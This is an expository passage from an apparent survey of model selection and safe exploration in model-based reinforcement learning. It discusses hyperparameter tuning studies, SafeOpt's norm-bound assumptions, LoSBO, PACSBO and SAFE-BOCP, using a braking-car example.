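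In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) observed a model that had low loss on its own data but predicted poorly elsewhere. They used PETS (Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling), which learns the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks and plans by simulating many action sequences. They trained 40 agents on HalfCheetah, a running task for a simulated two-legged robot, and varied only how far ahead each agent planned. On the agents' own most recent data, the models of the five worst agents had a lower loss than those of the five best. The worst agents kept falling over, and their models had learned to predict falls very well.

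Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on trajectories from other policies. The two groups had similar losses on low-reward trajectories, but the worst agents' models had a far higher loss on trajectories with medium or high reward. An engineer who picked the agent with the lowest loss on its own data would have chosen one that could only fall over.

### The best class changes as data accumulate

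Even when the data come from the right distribution, the best model class depends on how much data there is. Suppose the car's friction really changes linearly with speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over the speeds in the data. Each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. After $n$ measurements, the expected squared errors at the measured speeds are

$$\text{constant: } 0.01^2 + \frac{0.05^2}{n}, \qquad \text{straight line: } \frac{2\cdot 0.05^2}{n}.$$

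The constant has an error that no amount of data removes, but the line has two parameters to estimate from noisy data instead of one. After 10 measurements the constant is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.019 against 0.022 for the line. After 100 the line is more accurate, with 0.007 against 0.011. The better choice changes at 25 measurements, but an engineer can't calculate that number in advance without knowing how strongly friction depends on speed.

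A model class that is too large also worsens performance during learning. According to Lee and colleagues, some regret bounds for linear models with $d$ features grow in proportion to $d^{3/2}$, so ten times as many features make such a bound about 32 times as large. If the model has too few features, the bound typically no longer holds, or the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes and the agent never stops losing reward.

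### Why refitting the class invalidates a confidence bound

The confidence bounds in safe exploration assume that the kernel and norm bound stay fixed from the beginning. This conflicts with starting with a simple class and revising it as data arrive, which seems natural. Barsce and colleagues note that users of Gaussian processes in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to an unknown function in few trials, usually refit the kernel's settings after every iteration.

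The car's kernel had a length scale of 5 m/s, which determines how far apart two speeds must be before their friction values are nearly unrelated. Suppose all measurements between 5 and 10 m/s show a friction of about 0.7. A function that barely changes explains these data best, so refitting might raise the length scale to 50 m/s. With 100 measurements at 10 m/s and the multiplier of 5.1 from before, the interval for friction at 20 m/s would then change from 0.61 ± 0.51 to 0.70 ± 0.10. If model B is right, the true value is 0.5, which the new interval excludes. The interval narrows because the longer length scale makes low-speed data count as evidence about high speeds, even though the agent has measured nothing above 10 m/s.

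One remedy is to list the possible kernels in advance and divide the permitted failure probability among them. With 20 kernels, the multiplier would rise only from 5.1 to 5.8. This protects the bound against selection based on random noise. It does not help if the agent selects a kernel whose norm bound is false, because the interval for that kernel was never valid.

### Tuning before learning or during it

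Researchers distinguish between static tuning, which finds one setting for the whole of training, and dynamic tuning, which changes the setting along the way. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, define static tuning as the search for

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[c(i,\theta)\big],$$

where $c(i,\theta)$ is the cost of training with hyperparameters $\theta$ on task $i$. Dynamic tuning instead looks for a rule that picks $\theta$ according to the current state of the learning process. If early selection were always adequate, such a rule would bring no benefit.

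Zhang and colleagues compared static and dynamic tuning of PETS on five simulated robot tasks. They chose the static settings with random search, which trains every candidate in full, and Hyperband, which trains many candidates briefly and continues only with the best. For dynamic tuning they used population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. Every few trials, the worst 20% copy the networks and settings of the best 20% and then usually change the settings slightly. They also tested a variant that could return to earlier checkpoints.

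The settings that human experts had chosen were far from the best on some tasks. The tuned agents earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about ten times as much on HalfCheetah. The gains on the other tasks were smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether short training runs can identify the settings that will do best in long ones. On each of four tasks, they ranked the settings after short and long training and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The table shows the correlations between the shortest and longest runs, which were 8 and 80 trials for Pusher and 33 and 300 for the other tasks. Pusher is a robot arm, and Daisy is a six-legged robot.

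| Task | Planner settings | Model-training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Hopper | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Daisy | −0.66 | −0.37 |

Zhang and colleagues take the weak and negative correlations as a sign that different stages of training need different settings. But each correlation is calculated from only six settings, and none of the eight differs significantly from zero. Hyperband also stops training the settings that do worst early on, so the six that remain are fairly similar in quality, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

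A more concrete reason to change settings during training is that the best planning horizon can change. In the HalfCheetah experiment with 40 agents, those with short horizons did well in the first ten trials but never learned the faster ways of moving. Those with long horizons did worse at first because the model was still inaccurate. The best horizon also increased during training on Hopper and Pusher, but population-based training shortened the horizon on Daisy, so a designer could not have relied on a general rule that horizons should grow.

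The dynamic methods' advantage was less clear when Zhang and colleagues reran the best settings and schedules with five new random seeds. Dynamic schedules did better than static settings on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah. A schedule that worked in one run often failed in another, even on the same task. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the agents started from different initial conditions. They recommend dynamic tuning when only the final performance matters, and static tuning when the settings must work in several runs.

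Another result shows how closely the settings depend on the data. In Zhang and colleagues' population-based training, an agent that copied a better agent's networks and settings normally copied its recorded data too. When agents did not copy the data, performance on HalfCheetah fell by 25% if the planner was being tuned and by 75% if model training was being tuned.

Neither approach would be safe on a real machine. For the larger tasks, each search took about 12,000 trials of up to 1,000 steps. At 60 steps per second, a single robot would need up to about 56 hours of continuous operation. Most of the static model-training settings produced agents that learned no useful behaviour, so the robot would spend many of those hours falling.

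Eimer and colleagues offer some evidence for early selection, though from model-free algorithms. In their experiments, good settings usually led to fast learning early in training, and bad ones soon fell behind. Tuning with a budget of ten full training runs often matched or beat the best result from sweeps of 125 runs. When tuning many hyperparameters, their dynamic method usually changed the settings no more than once. However, the best settings still varied between tasks and random seeds. Model-free agents also have no dynamics model that could become more reliable for long plans as the data grow.

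### Selecting a model from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing recordings, but its new policy may visit states that the recordings don't cover. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) tested how well engineers can choose a dynamics model under these conditions.

Yang and colleagues used MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which trains a policy inside a learned model and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOPO normally picks the model with the lowest validation loss, which is the prediction loss on held-out recordings. The alternative is to train a policy in each candidate model, estimate from the recordings how much reward that policy would earn (off-policy evaluation), and pick the model with the highest estimate. They compared both rules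 with the best of 150 candidate models on three simulated walking and running tasks. The numbers are average total rewards.

| Task | Best candidate | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by off-policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker2d | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss led to a policy with about 1% of the best policy's reward on Walker2d, but 90% on HalfCheetah. Off-policy evaluation did well on Walker2d but poorly on Hopper. An engineer with only the recordings would have no obvious way to know which rule to trust. Each data set in these tasks contained a million transitions, so the amount of data was not the problem.

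Yang and colleagues propose choosing the model through a few real trials instead. Their method, BOMS, uses a Gaussian process whose inputs are dynamics models. It treats two models as similar if they predict similar next states and rewards, so a trial with one model also gives information about similar ones. In each round, it picks a model that looks promising or whose performance is uncertain, trains a policy in it and runs the policy in the environment. After the last round, it returns the model whose policy collected the most reward.

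Across nine data sets from these tasks, Yang and colleagues measured how much reward each rule lost by not choosing the best model. A score of 0 means the rule found the best candidate, and 100 means the resulting policy earned no reward. The validation rule averaged 46.5 and off-policy evaluation 42.2. BOMS averaged 27.7 after five rounds and 15.7 after twenty. Five rounds use at most 25,000 real steps, equal to 2.5% of the recorded data.

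The older rules still did better than BOMS in some cases (lower scores are better). On Walker2d data that mixed medium and expert performance, off-policy evaluation scored 19.4, while BOMS scored 74.3 even after twenty rounds. On one Hopper data set, the validation rule scored 3.1 and BOMS scored 5.2.

BOMS can correct a poor choice of model with a few real trials, but it also has to run policies that may turn out to be bad. In the braking example, it could discover that B is right by running the policy from A and crashing. The agent therefore needs other protection during the trials. Yang and colleagues state that BOMS does not guarantee safety by itself and suggest combining it with a backup policy or a filter on actions.

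### A sweep of 174 variations

Designers might hope to avoid these problems by finding settings that work well on standard tasks and reusing them on a new one. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) examines how far this works for MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), which uses SAC, a model-free algorithm, to train a policy on both real transitions and transitions simulated by a learned ensemble.

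MBPO learned faster than SAC alone on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then ran it with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and includes similar robots. MBPO did no better than a random policy on six of these 15 tasks, while SAC learned normally.

To see whether better settings would help, they varied the size of the networks, the learning rate, how often the ensemble was retrained and how much simulated data it produced, among other things. They tested 93 combinations on a task in which a one-legged robot must stand, with three runs of 50,000 steps per combination. They tested another 81 combinations on both that task and one in which a humanoid must stand, with one run of 200,000 steps per combination on each task. In total, they tested 174 combinations in 441 runs.

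None of them led to a meaningful improvement. The best return in the sweep of 93 combinations was 93, reached in a single run before the return collapsed again, while SAC averaged 300 after the same number of steps. Some settings reduced the model's prediction error, but the policy still failed to improve.

A small change in the environment can cause such a failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers changed Gym's Hopper only by removing the rule that ends an episode early, and MBPO then failed there too. Without this rule, a robot that falls stays on the ground until the episode ends, so the data contain many more states in which the robot has fallen.

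However, the sweep is weaker evidence about model selection than the number 174 suggests, because it covered only ensembles of neural networks with one type of architecture, and 95% of the policy's training data was always simulated. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also gave MBPO a perfect model, taken from the simulator. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC, so part of the problem is how MBPO uses simulated data. The researchers also note that DreamerV3, another algorithm that trains on simulated experience, does very well on the DeepMind tasks. Their results show that success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on another, but not that every model chosen in advance will fail.

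### When early selection is good enough

One argument for choosing early is that the choice is unimportant if the class is flexible enough. A class that only requires friction to stay between 0.5 and 0.7 at every speed contains both A and B. An agent that guards against every model in this class first brakes from 20 m/s when it is 40.8 m from the wall. If B is right, the agent stops 7.3 m short and learns the correct stopping distance without a crash.

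The flexible class helps here because the agent acts on the whole range of models that fit the data. An agent that acts only on the best fit could still pick A from the same class. An ensemble of neural networks may also miss part of the range.

A more flexible class can also make the agent more cautious. If friction could be as low as 0.1, the agent would have to begin its first stop from 20 m/s when it is 204 m from the wall. A flexible class is therefore adequate if it contains a sufficiently accurate model, the agent accounts for every plausible model in it, and the agent can still learn despite the resulting caution.

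With a good simulator, designers can compare candidates in dangerous states without harm. They could crash the simulated car as often as necessary to find out whether A or B predicts hard stops better. But if the simulator's programmers assumed constant friction, A will predict the simulated stops better at every speed. The simulator has to reproduce the effects that distinguish the candidates, at least in the states the final policy will visit.

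Tuning in a simulator can also favour settings that exploit its faults. In Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, some tuned agents learned to cartwheel so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical error. The search scored this as excellent performance. Testing candidates in several simulators that differ in plausible ways would reduce the risk, but only for the differences the designers thought to include.

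Prior data can be enough to choose the model if they cover the right situations. Suppose professional drivers have recorded hard stops from 20 m/s on a test track with no wall. A and B disagree about how fast the car slows from the first moment of braking, so a few of these records are enough to choose between them if the speedometer is reasonably accurate. Even a million records below 10 m/s would not be enough. With the records from 20 m/s, ordinary held-out selection works well, provided that the new policy stays close to the recorded states and actions and that one of the candidates is accurate enough there for the safety margin.

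These conditions are most realistic for a familiar machine doing a familiar job, but even then the choice of model may not stay valid. If worn tyres or a wet road make friction depend more strongly on speed, a model class that passed every test last year may no longer contain a good model, and the old recordings can't show this.

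## What happens when the safety guarantee rests on a wrong assumption?

The Gaussian process bounds used in safe exploration hold only if the designers chose a suitable kernel and norm bound before the first measurement. Researchers have measured the effects of a wrong choice most directly in safe Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning controllers on real machines. It learns how well the machine performs with each controller setting, without learning the dynamics. But it relies on the same confidence intervals, $\mu_n(x) \pm \beta_n\sigma_n(x)$, as the methods that learn dynamics safely, so the same assumptions can fail.

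### How SafeOpt tunes a controller

Bayesian optimization is well established in this role. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used it on hardware. In each trial, the machine runs with one setting for a while and the algorithm records a noisy score. The best-known safe version is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015.

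Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the algorithm in detail. Let $f(x)$ be the machine's true performance under setting $x$, and call a setting safe if $f(x) \ge h$ for a known threshold $h$. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that the designers know to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast performance can change between settings. After each trial it computes the lower end $\ell_t(x)$ of every confidence interval and expands the safe set to

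$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\,x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\,\},$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two settings. A new setting $x'$ enters the set if its performance would stay above the threshold even in the worst case. In that case, performance at $x$ is at the bottom of its interval and falls as steeply as $L$ allows on the way to $x'$.

Suppose the car always starts to brake 31 m from the wall, and we tune its approach speed, up to 20 m/s. Performance is the distance left when the car stops, and the threshold is zero. If friction is never below 0.5, each additional m/s of speed reduces this distance by at most 4.1 m, so $L = 4.1$. If the lower limit on the distance left at 15 m/s is 12 m, the car may try speeds up to 2.9 m/s higher, or 17.9 m/s.

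SafeOpt selects from the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might allow it to certify new settings as safe. Of these, it tries the one with the widest confidence interval. If all its assumptions hold, it avoids every unsafe setting with probability at least $1-\delta$ and converges to the best setting it can reach safely.

### A fixed multiplier instead of the proven one

The multiplier $\beta$ used in the safety proof includes the norm bound $B$, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a $\beta$ of at least 10. Intervals that wide can prevent the algorithm from exploring at all. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Koller and Berkenkamp's experiments with learned dynamics also used $\beta = 2$.

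To measure how often this shortcut fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, all taken between 0 and 1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. Part of the function fell outside this range in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the 100 functions.

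The large standard deviation shows that the failures were concentrated in some of the functions. If each function had failed either every time or never, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450, which is not much higher. This makes sense because three quarters of the interval contained no data. With the usual kernel variance of 1, the margin far from any measurement stays at ±2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach up to 10. If it exceeds 2 there, the bound fails whatever the measured values are. An engineer tuning one machine therefore can't treat 27% as that machine's risk, which may be close to 0% or 100%.

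A wrong interval causes harm only if it leads the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting and then try it. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with $\beta = 2$ on 100 test functions, and 3.95% of runs violated the safety threshold at least once. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. No run violated the threshold when they used the proven multiplier and the true norm.

### A norm bound that is too low or too high

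The proven multiplier protects the machine only if the norm bound $B$ is correct. Fiedler and colleagues repeated the test with the proven formula but set $B$ to 2.5 instead of 10. On the same test function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs violated the threshold, although no more than about 100 should have done so at $\delta = 0.01$.

The table shows the results over all 100 functions. Final performance is how far the function's value at the chosen setting is above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum.

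| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The guarantee applies to every function separately. With the norm bound set to 2.5, the worst function's violation rate was 13 times the permitted 1%, although the average rate was only 0.859%. An engineer who checked the algorithm on a collection of test problems and looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee held.

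A wrong kernel can also cause violations. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt violated the threshold even with the correct norm bound. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong, and the experiment shows only that violations occur, not how often. Using a kernel smoother than the one that generated the functions made essentially no difference when the length scale was right.

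The last two rows of the table show why designers can't just choose a very large norm bound. Even with the correct value, nearly a third of the runs never got started, and doubling the bound raised that share to two thirds. In the earlier example, the car measured a friction of 0.68 at 5 m/s and used a norm bound of 1, so it could rely on a friction of at least 0.59 there. With a bound of 20, the lower limit would be 0.21, even though the car had just measured 0.68 at that speed. A safe learner with such wide intervals can certify hardly anything new, so it never collects the data that would narrow them.

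### Why designers can't tune or look up the norm

In most of machine learning, an engineer would tune $\beta$ by trial and error, lowering it until problems appear. With a hard safety constraint, the first problem is the accident the constraint was meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues therefore insist that the parameters that ensure safety must be right before the first trial. Tuning is reasonable if a crash only wastes an experiment, but then the algorithm is searching cautiously rather than meeting a hard constraint.

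The alternative is to derive the norm from what engineers know about the machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that this is not possible at present. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that is high for functions that oscillate quickly, but engineers cannot use any of these descriptions to get a reliable number from what they ordinarily know.

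For the braking car, a norm bound of 1 implies that friction stays between 0.5 and 0.7, but a function can stay in that range and have a larger norm. A designer who knows only the range could therefore wrongly choose 1 as the bound. With the car's kernel, any function that equals 0.7 at 5 m/s and 0.5 at 20 m/s has a norm of at least 1.42. Model B from the previous section, in which friction is constant up to 10 m/s and then falls, also stays in the range, but no finite norm bound covers it because this kernel's function space contains only smooth functions and model B has a sharp bend.

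Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out that a finite number of samples generally gives only an underestimate of the norm. Many functions pass through the same points. The learner can compute the one with the smallest norm, but the true function may vary more between and beyond the measurements. For the car, a perfect measurement of 0.7 at 5 m/s proves only that the norm is at least 1. The car would have to measure the friction at 20 m/s to discover that the norm is at least 1.42, but it first needs a valid norm bound to know whether a stop from that speed is safe.

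Some recent methods still take the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norms of the reward and constraint functions are known. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), whose method tunes several machines together, assumes a known upper bound on the norm that holds for every machine at every step.

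### Assuming a maximum slope

SafeOpt already uses a Lipschitz constant to extend its safe set. Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on this constant alone, together with a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), replaces SafeOpt's rule with

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\,x : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h\,\},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the score measured at the last setting $x_{t-1}$. The proof takes one line. The true performance at $x_{t-1}$ is at least $y_{t-1} - E$, and on the way to $x$ it can fall by at most $L$ times the distance, so every setting in the set is safe.

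The Gaussian process now only helps decide which safe setting to try next. A wrong kernel or multiplier can make the search slow but not unsafe, so engineers may tune $\beta$ freely, even while the machine is running. If $L$ and $E$ are valid, the guarantee also holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

On the 100 test functions, LoSBO never violated the threshold, and only 0.018% of runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt in the table. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it explores poorly on some unusual functions, though they never observed this.

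These results don't show what happens if $L$ is wrong, because the researchers calculated it from the true test functions and added 10%. Suppose the car's friction follows model B, a stop from 15 m/s leaves 13.8 m to the wall, and the noise limit is 0.5 m. With $L = 4.1$, LoSBO certifies speeds up to 18.2 m/s, all of which are safe. Designers who believed friction was 0.7 at every speed would calculate $L = 2.9$ and certify speeds up to 19.5 m/s. From 19.5 m/s the car needs 31.5 m to stop, so it would hit the wall.

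Fiedler and colleagues suggest using physical knowledge or accurate simulations to find a reliable constant. Estimating it on the machine itself would require trials that already have to be safe. The noise limit can also be a problem, since normally distributed noise is unbounded.

A valid constant may also be too large to be useful. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, the state slowly returns to its resting point, and a deviation has almost vanished after 100,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, the deviation grows exponentially, reaching about 22,000 times its original size over the same number of steps. The paper uses this example to show that a function's norm can be large near unsafe settings, but the function's slope can be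 large there too. A Lipschitz constant that covers such a steep region allows only very small steps everywhere else.

LoSBO thus still relies on an assumption, but an engineer can compare the assumed maximum slope with the physics of the machine, which isn't possible with an abstract norm.

### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms first predicts the norm from the data collected so far.

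PACSBO then checks the prediction against a large number of random functions that pass through the measured points, up to noise. If $q$ of these functions have norms $N_1, \dots, N_q$, the norm bound has to satisfy

$$B \ge \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} N_j + (N_{\max} - N_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest norms that the random functions can have. The second term allows for the fact that the algorithm averages over a limited sample. As the data increase, they constrain the random functions more tightly. For three toy examples with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

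The formula guarantees a valid bound with probability $1-\delta$ only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Designers influence this average by choosing the number of kernel terms in each random function and the range of their coefficients. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, data are scarce and the range of coefficients is too narrow. They also leave a proof of the algorithm's safety to future work.

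Their later paper with Krishnan supplies this proof. Its method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and picks a value near the top, instead of using the average. With the paper's settings, it ignores fewer than 80 of the largest norms. If the neural network's estimate is higher than the value picked, the method uses that estimate. The proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the 1,000 norms.

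The resulting guarantee is weaker than those above. With the chosen settings, there is 99% confidence that the algorithm has at least an 89% probability of avoiding every violation. Requiring a higher probability would raise the norm bound and slow exploration.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But the researchers built these functions much like the random functions, as sums of many kernel terms with random centres, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when the true function is of a different kind.

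Other experiments used less artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies for six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a running robot, and then changed the environment, for instance by adding wind. Their algorithm improved all six policies without violating the safety threshold, by adding a constant correction to each policy's actions. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when its norm bound was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the bound was high. On a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, neither PACSBO nor the later algorithm caused a failure, but these tests lasted only 15 and 30 trials.

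Part of this success comes from estimating a separate norm for each small region around the measurements. If performance changes steeply only near unsafe settings, the algorithm can be less cautious where performance varies gently. Working in small regions also allows a finer grid in each one, which makes tasks with up to eight settings manageable.

These methods replace a guess about the norm with a guess about the distribution of possible functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function. The advantage is that the algorithm can correct its norm bound as data arrive. But if the random functions are very different from the real one, the probabilities in the theorem are of little use.

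Wenzel and colleagues take another approach that does not rely on random functions. They measure the target function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points. This norm rises towards the true one, and for certain kernels there is a theorem about how fast the remaining gap shrinks. The method fits the curve

$$\lVert s_h \rVert^2 \approx c - c'\,h^{b}$$

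to the results, where $s_h$ is the function fitted on a grid with spacing $h$. The constants $c$, $c'$ and $b$ come from the fit, and $\sqrt{c}$ is the estimated norm. A second version estimates an upper bound in a similar way.

The theorem applies only to functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel that the car uses. The method also needs noise-free measurements from every part of the range, and taking them must cause no harm. Engineers can collect such measurements when they approximate a slow but trusted controller with a faster one, because they can query the slow controller on a computer. An agent on an unfamiliar road cannot, so for safe exploration the method only replaces the need for a norm bound with the need for safe access to the whole function.

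### Letting the function space grow

If nobody knows how complex the function is, the learner could start with a simple class of functions and enlarge it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed this in 2019 for ordinary Bayesian optimization. As Tokmak and colleagues describe it, the algorithm gradually shortens the kernel's length scale and raises the norm bound, which enlarges the function space until it contains the true function.

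This removes the need to know the right values in advance, but it gives no protection until the space is large enough, and the algorithm can't detect when that has happened. Suppose the car starts with a norm bound of 1 and raises it by 0.1 after every tenth stop, while the true function has a norm of 1.5. For the first 50 stops, the bound is too low, and the intervals computed from it may exclude the true friction. These early mistakes matter little if the aim is only to find the best setting eventually, because later data correct them, but with a hard safety constraint, one of them may be a crash. Fiedler and colleagues therefore warn that this kind of scheme may sample unsafe inputs.

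### Limiting the rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the safety function. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, allows some violations but guarantees that they stay within a set rate, such as 10% of all trials. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's error margins according to how often they have recently been wrong.

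The algorithm keeps a running measure $\Delta_t$ of how many violations have occurred compared with how many it can afford. After each trial it updates

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha'),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The internal target $\alpha'$ is slightly below the permitted rate $\alpha$ in typical settings. The higher $\Delta_t$ is, the larger the multiplier $\beta$ becomes. Once $\Delta_t$ reaches 1, $\beta$ is infinite and the algorithm may only repeat settings that the designers originally certified as safe.

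For example, with 100 trials, a permitted violation rate of 10%, an adjustment of $\eta = 0.5$ and a starting value of $\Delta_1 = 0.95$, the formula for the internal target gives $\alpha' = 0.09$. The search begins with $\beta = 1.96$, close to the usual shortcut. If the first trial is unsafe, $\Delta$ rises to 1.41 and the algorithm has to use known safe settings for the next ten trials, each of which lowers $\Delta$ by about 0.045. Exploration then resumes with $\beta = 2.01$. Even if every new experiment failed, there would be at most ten violations in total.

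If the algorithm can observe without noise whether each trial was safe, this limit on the violation rate holds with certainty for any function. With noisy observations, a more cautious version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. As in LoSBO, a wrong kernel only makes the search less efficient, but here the user doesn't have to supply a maximum slope.

Designers give up the hard safety constraint, because the permitted rate of safety violations has to be above zero. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with a drug company that wants to limit how many of the molecules it tests have side effects. The method could also suit a small robot that survives most falls. A limit of ten crashes in 100 flights is useless for a helicopter, and the algorithm becomes more cautious only after the first crash.

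Like the other safe methods, SAFE-BOCP needs initial settings that are safe, and it returns to them whenever it has used up its allowance of violations. If they are not safe, even an infinite $\beta$ won't prevent another violation.

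## Can the model be chosen, or the choice avoided, while data arrive?

An agent that can't reliably choose a model class in advance can run several candidates and gradually favour those that earn the most reward. Alternatively, it can keep several models and take only actions that are safe under all of them.

### Eliminating classes that earn too little

Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Commit-Eliminate. It manages $L$ learners, each with its own model class, ordered from the simplest class to the most complex. For the car, the classes could be constant friction, friction that changes linearly with speed, and friction that follows any smooth curve. Each learner has a known regret bound. A learner whose class contains the true environment loses at most $R_i\sqrt{n}$ in reward over $n$ episodes, where $R_i$ is larger for more complex classes.

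In most episodes, the agent runs the simplest learner that it hasn't eliminated. With probability $1/t^{1/3}$ in episode $t$, it picks one of the more complex learners at random instead. This probability is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1,000,000. Only the learner that ran receives the new data. After an initial period, the agent eliminates its current learner $i$ for good if some more complex learner $j$ satisfies

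$$n_i(\bar g_j - \bar g_i) > C\Big(R_i\sqrt{n_i} + H\sqrt{L\ln(1/\delta)}\;n_i^{2/3} + H\sqrt{n_i\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of episodes that learner $i$ has run, $\bar g_i$ is its average reward per episode, $H$ is the length of an episode and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the reward that learner $i$ has missed compared with learner $j$. On the right, $R_i\sqrt{n_i}$ is the reward that a learner with a correct class may lose while learning, and the other terms allow for chance. A learner with a correct class therefore passes the test with high probability, while one with a wrong class passes only as long as its average reward is close to that of the more complex learners.

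If the agent knew the right learner in advance, its regret over $T$ episodes would grow in proportion to $T^{1/2}$. The regret bound for Explore-Commit-Eliminate grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 over a million episodes. Exploring more often would expose a wrong class sooner but waste more episodes on needlessly complex learners. Exploring with probability $1/t^{1/3}$ in episode $t$ balances these two effects.

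Lee and colleagues also prove a faster rate for cases where every simpler class yields less reward per episode than the right one by a fixed gap $\Delta$. If the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, the regret bound grows in proportion to $T^{1/2}$, plus a fixed term proportional to $R^4/\Delta^3$. With $R = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, $R^4/\Delta^3$ is ten million. The bound is then uninformative for a run of a million episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per episode, because regret cannot exceed one million.

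### Fitting every class to the same data

A recorded transition can train any dynamics model, whichever model chose the action. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Ramachandran (2021), in *Model Selection for Generic Reinforcement Learning*, use this to reduce the regret that selection adds. Their algorithm, ARL-GEN, works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, it fits every model class to all the data so far and picks the smallest class whose average loss is below a threshold. It then plans optimistically with that class until the epoch ends. Its regret grows in proportion to $T^{1/2}$, where $T$ now counts steps, and selection adds only a term proportional to $\log T$.

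This rate depends on an assumption called separability, which requires that in every state and for every action, any model from a class that is too small mispredicts the expected value of the next state by at least a fixed amount. The braking car violates this assumption, because a constant-friction model can fit every slow stop and still be wrong at high speed. ARL-GEN could then select constant friction.

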